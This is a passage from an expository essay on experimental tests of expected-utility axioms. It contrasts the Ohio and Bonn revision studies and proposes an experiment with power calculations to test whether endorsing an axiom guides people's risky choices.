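| Worse lottery | 10%: $1.25 | 5%: $9 | 85%: $9.75 |

The better lottery pays only five cents more on average. The largest gap in any question was $1.36. Since about a hundred original and revised decisions could have counted for payment, correcting even that choice raised a subject's expected earnings by only a cent or two. It may be sensible to leave such choices uncorrected. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls choices that could be better "improvable" rather than "mistakes", partly because a shortcut can be the best option for someone who counts the effort it saves.

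But if subjects were weighing effort against money, they should have corrected the costlier errors more often. Instead, they corrected 34% of violations in the question with the five-cent gap and 25% in the one with the $1.36 gap. They also corrected 79% of their violations of the repetition axiom, although Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked those questions because people were nearly indifferent between the options. Many subjects also cared about the outcome of revising. Before the revision stage, 46% said they would give up $1 to have their revised choices count for at least one axiom.

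Misunderstanding fits the pattern better. Subjects can easily see that they answered the same question in two different ways. It is much harder to see which lottery in the table is better, because the middle column compares $1.50 with $9. Subjects left 49% of their dominance conflicts in place, and it is hard to think of a reason to want the worse lottery. Regret is an unlikely motive, because the screen did not show what the other lottery would have paid in the same circumstances. In the online experiment, people who understood the instructions less well were also more likely to leave conflicts with independence in place.

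It remains possible that some subjects violated independence deliberately, since Allais gave people a reason to resist that axiom. The Ohio results don't show how many subjects had such a reason in mind, so the share of conflicts in which someone knowingly violated an axiom she still endorsed could be anywhere from zero to 37%.

### Intentional violations in Bonn

Herweg and colleagues doubted that the Ohio revision stage gave people a fair chance to reject an axiom, so they changed it in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. Every subject in Bonn reviewed every axiom, whether or not she had endorsed or violated it. She saw all her choices relevant to an axiom together, so that she could treat repeated violations as a reason to reject it. The screens showed what she had chosen and what the choice assistant would have chosen. Nielsen and Rehbeck had told their Ohio subjects that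 their choices were inconsistent with the rule. They regard this wording as neutral, but Herweg and colleagues think it was less neutral than their own.

With 237 subjects and four axioms, there were 948 combinations of a subject and an axiom. Herweg and colleagues classified each one by how it began and ended:

| Violated the axiom at first | Endorsed it at the end | Violated it at the end | Classification |
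|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Consistent with expected utility |
| Yes | Yes | No | Mistake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Intentional violation |
| Any other combination | | | Unclear |

About 59% of the cases were consistent with expected utility, 16% were unclear, and the remaining 25% were violations with a clear interpretation. Of these violations, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes, roughly the opposite of what the Ohio results seem to suggest.

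Part of the disagreement is over terminology. When a subject in Ohio endorsed an axiom, violated it and then gave it up, Nielsen and Rehbeck said that she had made a mistake in choosing the axiom. The Bonn study classifies the same behaviour as an intentional violation. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a subject who keeps both the axiom and the conflicting lotteries "inconsistent", while the Bonn study calls such a subject "unclear".

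### One subject under two sets of rules

The two studies also count different people. For example, a person might decline to let branch independence choose for her, make lottery choices that violate it, and then change nothing when given the chance to revise.

Suppose a participant did not select branch independence and made choices that violated it. In Ohio, the experimenters would not have shown her the conflict, counted it among the 468, or asked whether she stood by her choices. In Bonn, they would have shown her the choices next to the axiom and, if she kept them, recorded an intentional violation.

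Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 endorse an axiom and 40 do not, and that half of each violate it. Of the 30 endorsers who violate it, 16 change their lottery choices, 4 drop the axiom and 10 leave the conflict unresolved. All 20 non-endorsers who violate it behave like the woman.

| | Sided with the axiom | Rejected the axiom | Share rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only endorsers, as in Ohio | 16 | 4 | 20% |
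| Counting everyone, as in Bonn | 16 | 24 | 60% |

Results from the same 100 people could support the claim that violations are mostly mistakes or the claim that they are mostly intentional, depending on whether the experimenter counts people who violate an axiom they don't find appealing. An experimenter who wants to know what share of all violations people would defend has to include these people. But their behaviour is not evidence against Friedman and Savage's assumption, which concerns only people who find the axiom appealing.

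Herweg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the subjects who had endorsed each axiom at the start. The table compares their results with those from Ohio. It shows how often people ended up rejecting the axiom and keeping their lottery choices, as a percentage of the cases in which they clearly sided with one or the other.

| Axiom | Bonn, everyone | Bonn, endorsers only | Ohio, endorsers only |
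|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43–45% | 7% |
| Consistency (different versions) | 75% | 43–45% | 0% |
| Branch independence (different versions) | 91% | 63% | 0% |

Counting only endorsers lowers the Bonn figures by about 30 percentage points, so the choice of sample explains a good part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Bonn endorsers were much more willing than Ohio endorsers to reject each axiom except dominance, which they were much less willing to reject.

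The problems and axioms also differed. The Bonn versions of consistency and branch independence are more demanding than the Ohio versions, so people have better reasons to reject them. For transitivity, most of the Ohio conflicts came from the list of sure amounts, where an error is easy to admit. Both experiments also included sets of three lotteries based on earlier tests of regret theory. In Ohio, these produced only nine conflicts, of which subjects resolved five by changing their lottery choices and two by dropping the axiom. Nine conflicts are too few to tell whether Ohio subjects would have responded like Bonn subjects to similar problems.

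### When doing nothing counts as a decision

When a subject violates an axiom and then changes nothing, the Bonn classification labels her case unclear if she had endorsed the axiom and her violation intentional if she had declined it. In neither case can inaction count as a mistake. A tired subject who never endorsed the axiom would therefore be classified the same way as someone who had thought about it carefully and rejected it.

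Herweg and colleagues recognise that fatigue could affect their results, since subjects kept their original decision about the axiom in 90% of all cases. They respond that subjects changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional violations, compared with 3% of the mistakes. This shows that some people rejected an axiom after seeing what it implied. But about 70% of the intentional violations came from people who had declined the axiom from the start, and who did not have to revise anything for their violations to count as intentional.

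The results from the group that saw the lotteries as plain lists are another reason for caution. In that format, the two questions testing consistency were identical, so people could violate the axiom only by answering the same question differently. Even so, 71% of the clear violations counted as intentional. It is hard to imagine a principle that would require choosing one lottery the first time and the other the second. More likely, many of these people were indifferent or saw no point in changing an answer. Some may have liked choosing each lottery once, since either answer could count for payment.

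The results with plain lists also cast doubt on regret as the main reason for keeping a violation. Plain lists hide the comparisons that prompt regret, but the share of violations that were intentional was still 83% for transitivity and 87% for branch independence, close to the 73% and 91% in the main experiment. People may have had other reasons for their choices, or may not have wanted to revise anything in either format.

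Herweg and colleagues also classified each subject, counting someone as an intentional violator if she had violated at least one axiom and all her violations were intentional. Just over half of the people they could classify were intentional violators. But more than half of all subjects could not be classified, because they had at least one unclear case or a mixture of mistakes and intentional violations, so only 55 of the 237 subjects (23%) were intentional violators. Many of these had rejected only one axiom. The results are good evidence that a sizeable minority stand by some violations, but weak evidence that most people reject the axioms.

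### Revising choices without a general rule

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 students about retirement investments. Students who answered two equivalent questions differently could decide whether their answers should match without first reading or approving a general axiom.

On average, students revised their answers to fit the axioms. This suggests that people in Ohio did not correct their choices only because they had first committed to a rule. But the students had no money at stake, and the question itself may have pushed them towards consistency. Benjamin and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Ohio study, whose design they think encouraged people to endorse the axioms without comparable pressure to reject them. The students reconsidered their answers over several rounds, which helps show whether people settle on an answer or keep changing their minds. The Ohio and Bonn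 subjects could revise each decision only once.

Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman gave people even less guidance in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions* (2024). Their participants divided a budget between risky options and could later revise their decisions. Nobody mentioned an axiom or pointed out a conflict. Herweg and colleagues list this study among those that, overall, found choices closer to expected utility theory after people reconsidered them.

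Participants never see a rule with this method, so they can't be obeying one to please the experimenter. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, they also get no new information about what their choices imply. A revised choice may differ from the first without being better. Participants who leave an inconsistency in place may not have noticed it, so we can't call it deliberate.

### Correction depends on a prompt

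When their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, participants in the Ohio study chose to change the lottery choices much more often than they chose to give up the axiom. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar tendency without asking anyone to endorse a rule. These results support the assumption that people would rather not knowingly violate axioms they find appealing, though the support is stronger for the simpler axioms than for independence, the axiom that Allais disputed.

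Friedman and Savage also needed people to satisfy the axioms without being shown their violations. In Ohio, subjects had 1,584 opportunities to violate an axiom they had endorsed, and did so 468 times (30%). They later corrected 218 of those violations, which reduced the rate to about 16%. People left more than half of their violations uncorrected even after a computer had found every conflict, displayed the relevant choices together and explained what the axiom required.

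The computer identified the conflicts for the subjects and did most of the reasoning needed to resolve them. Outside an experiment, someone who buys insurance in April and a lottery ticket in June usually makes each decision without anyone reminding her of the other. A financial adviser could help as the computer did in Ohio, by showing a client two inconsistent investments side by side and asking which one she wants to change. Neither the Ohio nor the Bonn experiment tested subjects on new lotteries after they had revised their choices, so we don't know whether someone who had corrected one violation would have avoided the next.

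## How to test each bridging premise

The revision screens in Ohio removed several obstacles at once. A subject who then changed her choice might earlier have missed the connection between her choices, or seen it but misjudged what followed from it. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter has to remove one obstacle at a time. The design below is a proposal for doing this, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

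### The problems and the procedure

The proposal tests branch independence, because it links the two halves of an Allais problem directly. Each participant faces these problems:

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| High-chance | $30 for sure | $40 with probability 0.20; $30 with 0.75; nothing with 0.05 |
| Low-chance | $30 with probability 0.25; nothing with 0.75 | $40 with probability 0.20; nothing with 0.80 |

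Both options in the high-chance problem include a 75% chance of $30. In the low-chance problem, that shared 75% chance pays nothing. The axiom therefore requires a person to choose the safer option in both problems or the riskier option in both.

Lim and Strzalecki devised this pair of problems, with prizes of 3 and 4, by altering Kahneman and Tversky's. The difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both problems, as in Allais's pair but not in Kahneman and Tversky's. Random errors that depend only on that difference therefore can't explain why the Allais pattern would be more common than its opposite. If it isn't more common, that would not establish expected utility theory, because some people who reject the theory will happen to satisfy the axiom on this pair. Lim and Strzalecki suggest repeating the test with slightly different values to detect these people.

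The session would go like this:

1. After a quiz on the instructions, the participant reads a general statement of the axiom and decides whether to let it choose for her, as in Ohio and Bonn.
2. She answers the high-chance problem.
3. She answers the low-chance problem in one of three formats, which the computer picks at random. In the *apart* format, 20 unrelated questions come in between. In the *together* format, the high-chance problem and her answer to it stay on the screen. The *marked* format adds a mark on the option that the rule would take, given that answer.
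4. For a random half of participants, the low-chance problem comes with a notice that they will learn what the option they turned down would have paid. The other half read that they will never find out.
5. Later she answers both problems again, in the same format.
6. At the end she sees the two problems side by side and decides whether the rule should choose for her in this particular pair.

Everyone answers the high-chance problem under the same conditions, so the formats can affect only the second choice. The bridging premises then have the following tests:

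| Premise | What varies | What the experimenter measures | Result that would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| She means the axiom to cover this case | A general statement of the axiom, or these two problems | Share of endorsers who refuse the rule for this pair | Many refuse it, and most violations come from them |
| She notices that it applies | Apart or together | Endorsers' violation rate | The rate is lower when the problems are together |
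| She works out what it requires | Together or marked | Endorsers' violation rate | The rate is lower when the option is marked |
| She chooses without error | The same questions come up twice | Share of answers that change | Changes are frequent enough to account for many violations |
| She lets the axiom prevail | Whether she will learn what the other option paid | Allais pattern among endorsers who saw the mark and still want the rule for this pair | The pattern is more common when she will learn it |

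### Complications with each test

Suppose that 100 people endorse the axiom in general and 35 of them violate it. At the end, 30 of the 100 refuse to let the rule choose for this pair, including 25 of the 35 violators. The other 70 meant the axiom to cover this case, and 10 of them (14%) violated it. Most of the violations would come from exceptions that the general question missed.

However, people who have just broken a rule may claim an exception to justify themselves. Asking them before they choose would prevent this, but it would also put the two problems side by side, which the apart format is meant to avoid. An extra group could answer the question before choosing. If that group claimed far fewer exceptions, self-justification would be a likely reason. Another way to make a general endorsement better informed, suggested by Nielsen and Rehbeck, is to show people sets of choices that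 satisfy or break a rule before they decide whether to follow it.

Noticing that an axiom applies is hard to separate completely from working out what it requires. Seeing the problems together may help a person do both. A mark tells her that the rule applies, so no format can help her only with working out what it requires.

The size of each improvement also depends on which obstacle the experimenter removes first. Suppose endorsers notice the connection half the time, work out its implication half the time when they do notice, and never fail after that. They then succeed 25% of the time in the apart format, 50% in the together format, and 100% in the marked format. Marking seems to help twice as much as showing the problems together, although the two steps were equally hard. If endorsers who noticed the connection worked out its implication only 10% of the time, showing the problems together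 would raise their success only from 5% to 10%. An experimenter who tested only the apart and together formats might wrongly conclude that people had already noticed the connection when the problems were apart.

Some people may choose any option that is marked. A small comparison group should therefore see an identically worded mark on the option that follows from the control axiom. If this group chooses the marked option just as often, the axiom doesn't explain the fall in violations.

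The experimenter can estimate the rate of slips from the repeated questions, using the method applied earlier to the Ohio data. If 18% of answers change, slips alone would produce violations in about 18% of cases. Slips would then fully explain a violation rate of 18% among endorsers, but at a rate of 30%, the other premises would have to explain the remaining 12 percentage points. The experimenter could also ask half the participants to confirm each choice on a screen that repeats it in words. This would catch wrong clicks, but not lapses of attention while comparing the lotteries.

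Regret needs the most care. Suppose that one of a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize. If the tickets line up as in Savage's table, the shared part cancels out and the possible regrets are the same in both problems, so regret can't explain why someone chooses differently. In the low-chance problem, the riskier option should therefore win on tickets 1 to 20 and the safer one on tickets 76 to 100. The invented formula from the discussion of dominance, in which missing out on *m* dollars feels like losing *m*²/100, shows the effect. For someone who otherwise goes by average payoffs, the riskier option is better by

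8.00 − 7.50 = $0.50

if she will never learn the other result, and by

(8.00 − 0.25 × 9) − (7.50 − 0.20 × 16) = $1.45

if she will. This push towards the riskier option creates violations only among people who took the sure $30 before. Among those who took the riskier option in the high-chance problem, it makes consistent choices more likely. For this reason the test counts the Allais pattern and not all violations.

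Changing the layout of the lotteries would be a less reliable way to make regret salient. In the main experiment of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg and colleagues gave 122 of the 237 subjects tables with a column for each range of tickets. The other 115 saw lists that gave the same information line by line. Studies from the early 1990s had found that such lists greatly weaken regret-like effects, but Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference between the formats.

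Even a clear effect of the notice would not show why people violated the axiom. A participant who picks the riskier option to avoid regret may have decided that the rule should not apply here, or she may accept the rule but care more about avoiding regret. Her answer at the end of the session helps to distinguish the two. If she saw the mark, broke the rule and still wants the rule to choose for her in this pair, she probably accepts the axiom but acted on another motive.

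### The model and its predictions

The main analysis compares the apart and marked formats. Let *V* be 1 if a person violates the axiom on a pair of problems and 0 if she does not. Let *E* be 1 if she endorsed the axiom at the start, and *T* be 1 if she saw the transparent, marked format. The model is

V = β₀ + β₁E + β₂T + β₃(E × T) + error.

Here β₀ is the violation rate among non-endorsers in the apart format, and β₁ is the difference between endorsers and non-endorsers in that format. The coefficient β₂ is the effect of marking on non-endorsers, and the interaction, β₃, is the effect of marking on endorsers minus its effect on non-endorsers. In the marked format, endorsers therefore differ from non-endorsers by β₁ + β₃.

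If the bridging premises describe how endorsement works, it should lower violations mainly when people can easily see what the axiom requires. Take endorsers whose untutored preferences conflict with the axiom in half of all cases. In the apart format, they succeed half the time at noticing and half the time at working out, and 90% of the time at each of the two later steps. All four steps succeed in only 20% of cases. Marking makes the noticing and working-out steps certain, which raises this to 81%. If non-endorsers simply follow similar untutored preferences, the violation rates are:

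| | Apart | Marked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-endorsers | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Endorsers | 40% | 10% | −30 points |
| Difference | −10 points | −40 points | −30 points |

In the model, β₁ is −0.10, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −0.30. An experiment that used only the apart format could easily miss the difference, because it would be small in that format.

The simplest explanation for an interaction of zero is that the marks did not work. The experimenter can check this by paying some participants to identify the option that someone following the rule would choose. If they can identify it and endorsers still violate the axiom as often as everyone else in both formats, endorsement does not guide endorsers' choices even when it is obvious how the axiom applies. This could be because endorsers do not mean the axiom to cover these problems, or because other motives override it.

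Suppose instead that the violation rate is 10 points lower among endorsers than among others in both formats. Endorsement then predicts adherence equally well whether or not people see what the axiom requires. The endorsers probably already had preferences that fit the axiom and found it appealing for that reason. Alternatively, marking may help both groups equally, because many non-endorsers also like the axiom and declined it only because they expected to follow it without help.

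The interaction also depends on whether one measures change in percentage points or as a proportion. If marking cuts violations from 40% to 20% among non-endorsers and from 20% to 10% among endorsers, the drop in percentage points is larger for non-endorsers, but both groups halve their violations. The problems must also be hard enough that some violations remain in every format, or endorsers have no room to do better than others.

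### When participants decide whether to endorse

The computer assigns the formats at random, but participants decide for themselves whether to endorse the axiom. Comparing the formats therefore shows how marking affects endorsers and how it affects others, but not whether endorsement is the reason for any difference between these effects. Bansak (2017) argues in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* that when a treatment is random but the characteristic that may alter its effect is not, conventional methods give biased estimates of how changing that characteristic would change the treatment's effect.

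Differences in understanding could produce a misleading interaction. Suppose that endorsement has no effect, and that marking lowers violations by 20 points among people who understand the instructions and not at all among others. If 80% of endorsers and 40% of non-endorsers understand, marking lowers violations by 16 points among endorsers and 8 among non-endorsers, so the estimated interaction would be −8 points. This is a realistic worry because people who understood the instructions better in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment were more likely to endorse independence.

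One remedy is to compare endorsers and non-endorsers with the same quiz score. In the example, this would reduce the false interaction but not remove it, because a short quiz measures understanding only roughly. Participants have to take the quiz before deciding about the axiom, because people who endorse a rule may pay more attention to it afterwards, and controlling for that attention would hide part of the effect. Careful people might also both endorse more and benefit more from marks, for reasons that no quiz measures. With Bansak's framework, researchers can adjust for measured differences and then use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

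The other remedy is to encourage endorsement at random. Half of the participants could read a short argument for the axiom, such as Samuelson's coin toss, before deciding whether to let it choose for them. Suppose this raises endorsement from 60% to 80% and lowers violations from 40% to 38%. If the argument affects violations only by changing who endorses, the effect of endorsement is

(38 − 40) / (80 − 60) = −2/20 = −0.10,

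or 10 points fewer violations. Repeating the calculation in each format shows whether marking changes this effect.

The calculation requires random assignment, an argument that persuades some people, and two further assumptions. The first is that the argument doesn't cause anyone to reject the axiom. The second, more important assumption is that the argument affects choices only by changing whether people endorse the axiom. This is hard to believe, because a good argument for an axiom also teaches people how to apply it, so they would violate it less even if endorsing it had no effect. A small payment for letting the rule choose would avoid teaching people, but they would agree for the money, not because they accepted the axiom.

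It would be better to give both groups the same explanation and practice examples and vary only the closing paragraph. The experimenter could then test whether both groups identify what the rule requires equally well. Equal scores would make the assumption more plausible without proving it, since the closing paragraph could still keep the axiom on participants' minds. Even then, the estimate would apply only to people whose endorsement depended on that paragraph.

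Controlling for understanding takes little extra work and is enough for a study of prediction. Friedman and Savage could use endorsement as evidence even if it had no effect on anyone's choices. Random encouragement is worth the difficulty only if the question is whether persuading people to accept an axiom would make them follow it. It also needs far more participants. Detecting the fall from 40% to 38% in the example would take about 18,700 people.

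### How many participants the experiment needs

A smaller question is whether endorsers violate the axiom in 30% of cases and others in 40%. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. If a share *π* of *N* people endorse and each contributes one pair of problems, the required number is roughly

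N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70/π + 0.40 × 0.60/(1 − π)] / 0.10².

The squared term is about 7.85. With half of the people endorsing, *N* is

7.85 × (0.42 + 0.48) / 0.01 ≈ 700.

With 85% endorsing, as in Ohio, it is

7.85 × (0.247 + 1.6) / 0.01 ≈ 1,450.

The number of people needed doubles because only 15% of participants are then non-endorsers, which makes their violation rate hard to estimate. At the 61% endorsement rate of the main Bonn experiment, about 750 people would be enough.

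An interaction is harder to detect. Endorsers might violate the axiom in 40% of cases in the apart format and 30% in the marked format, while everyone else violates it in 40% of cases in both. Detecting that difference would take about 2,900 people if half of them endorsed the axiom, and 5,850 if 85% did. Adding the together format would increase either number by half. Bayle and colleagues paid their online participants an average of £3.64 for a 15-minute session. At that rate, 5,850 people would cost about £21,000, before any recruitment platform fees.

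Several pairs per person reduce these numbers, but by less than one might hope, because one person's answers resemble each other. If *r* is the correlation between a person's violations on different pairs, then with *k* pairs each, the required number of people is the original one multiplied by

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

For the comparison that needs 1,450 people with one pair each:

| Pairs per person | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
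|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 363 | 580 | 906 |
| 10 | 145 | 406 | 798 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the study would need at least 290 people, however many pairs it used. Adding pairs also tires participants and makes the link between problems easier to spot. The analysis has to allow for the correlation too, as Bayle and colleagues did in their reanalysis of the Ohio data.

The expected difference is a guess, and guesses based on published results tend to be too high. In the Ohio data that Bayle and colleagues used to plan their replication, people corrected violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives 54 points more often than violations of its control. They reduced this difference by a third in case it was inflated, and by a further 28% because online answers are noisier. That left about 26 points, but the replication found a difference of 14.

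### Revision, repetition and the choice of problems

After making their choices, all participants should get a chance to revise them, including those who refused the axiom and those whose choices satisfied it. In Ohio, only endorsers with a conflict could revise, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's main comparison of how people resolved conflicts used just 346 of 1,870 observations. Letting everyone revise avoids this loss and shows how often people change choices that already fit the axiom. If they do so nearly as often as violators change theirs, many apparent corrections are probably just new answers to a difficult question.

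Revising consistent choices as well tires participants, so Nielsen and Rehbeck left those revisions out. The Bonn experiment included them, and its sessions lasted 90 minutes, compared with about an hour in Ohio. A participant who answers ten pairs could revise two of them, picked at random. This keeps the session short but gives less information about each person.

Some participants should answer the problems again without seeing the axiom, their earlier answers or any conflict. Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015) included a similar control group in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*. Their subjects bet repeatedly on draws from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. One group saw the colour of each ball after betting on it, while the control group could learn only by thinking. Seeing the colours did not reduce violations of the principle, although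 Nicholls and colleagues had expected it to.

In the proposed experiment, the group that answers again without seeing the conflict would help measure how much of the revision comes from the prompt. If 50% of violators satisfy the axiom after seeing the conflict and 35% do so after merely answering again, the prompt accounts for 15 percentage points. Without this comparison, one might attribute all 50 to the prompt. However, this group provides no evidence about how people resolve a conflict they can see.

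The choice of problems limits what any of these rates can show. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked theirs to produce violations, and lotteries drawn entirely at random can't test the axiom. A compromise is to draw linked pairs at random by a published recipe. The computer could pick three prizes in whole dollars from $0 to $30, a shared part between 50% and 90%, and two different prizes for that part. Each participant would get different pairs, so the results wouldn't depend on one striking example. Anyone could use the recipe to draw pairs again. The results would describe an average over all the pairs the recipe can produce, but not over the choices people face in everyday life.

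Many of these pairs would be easy, which makes differences harder to detect. If half the participants endorsed the axiom, the experiment would need about 700 people to detect a difference between violation rates of 30% among endorsers and 40% among others. It would need about 5,100 if the rates were 6% and 8%, although the ratio between them is the same.

The experimenters should also preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Herweg and colleagues did this, as did Bayle and colleagues for their replication. Preregistration matters here because the analysis involves many choices that could change the answer, such as whether to pool axioms, whether to measure the interaction in points or proportions, and which careless participants to exclude. In Bonn, pooling the four axioms was enough to reverse the sign of the difference between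 endorsers and others. Preregistration prevents researchers from picking the analysis they like best after seeing the results. If they find a pattern they did not foresee, they must report it as exploratory and collect new data to test it.
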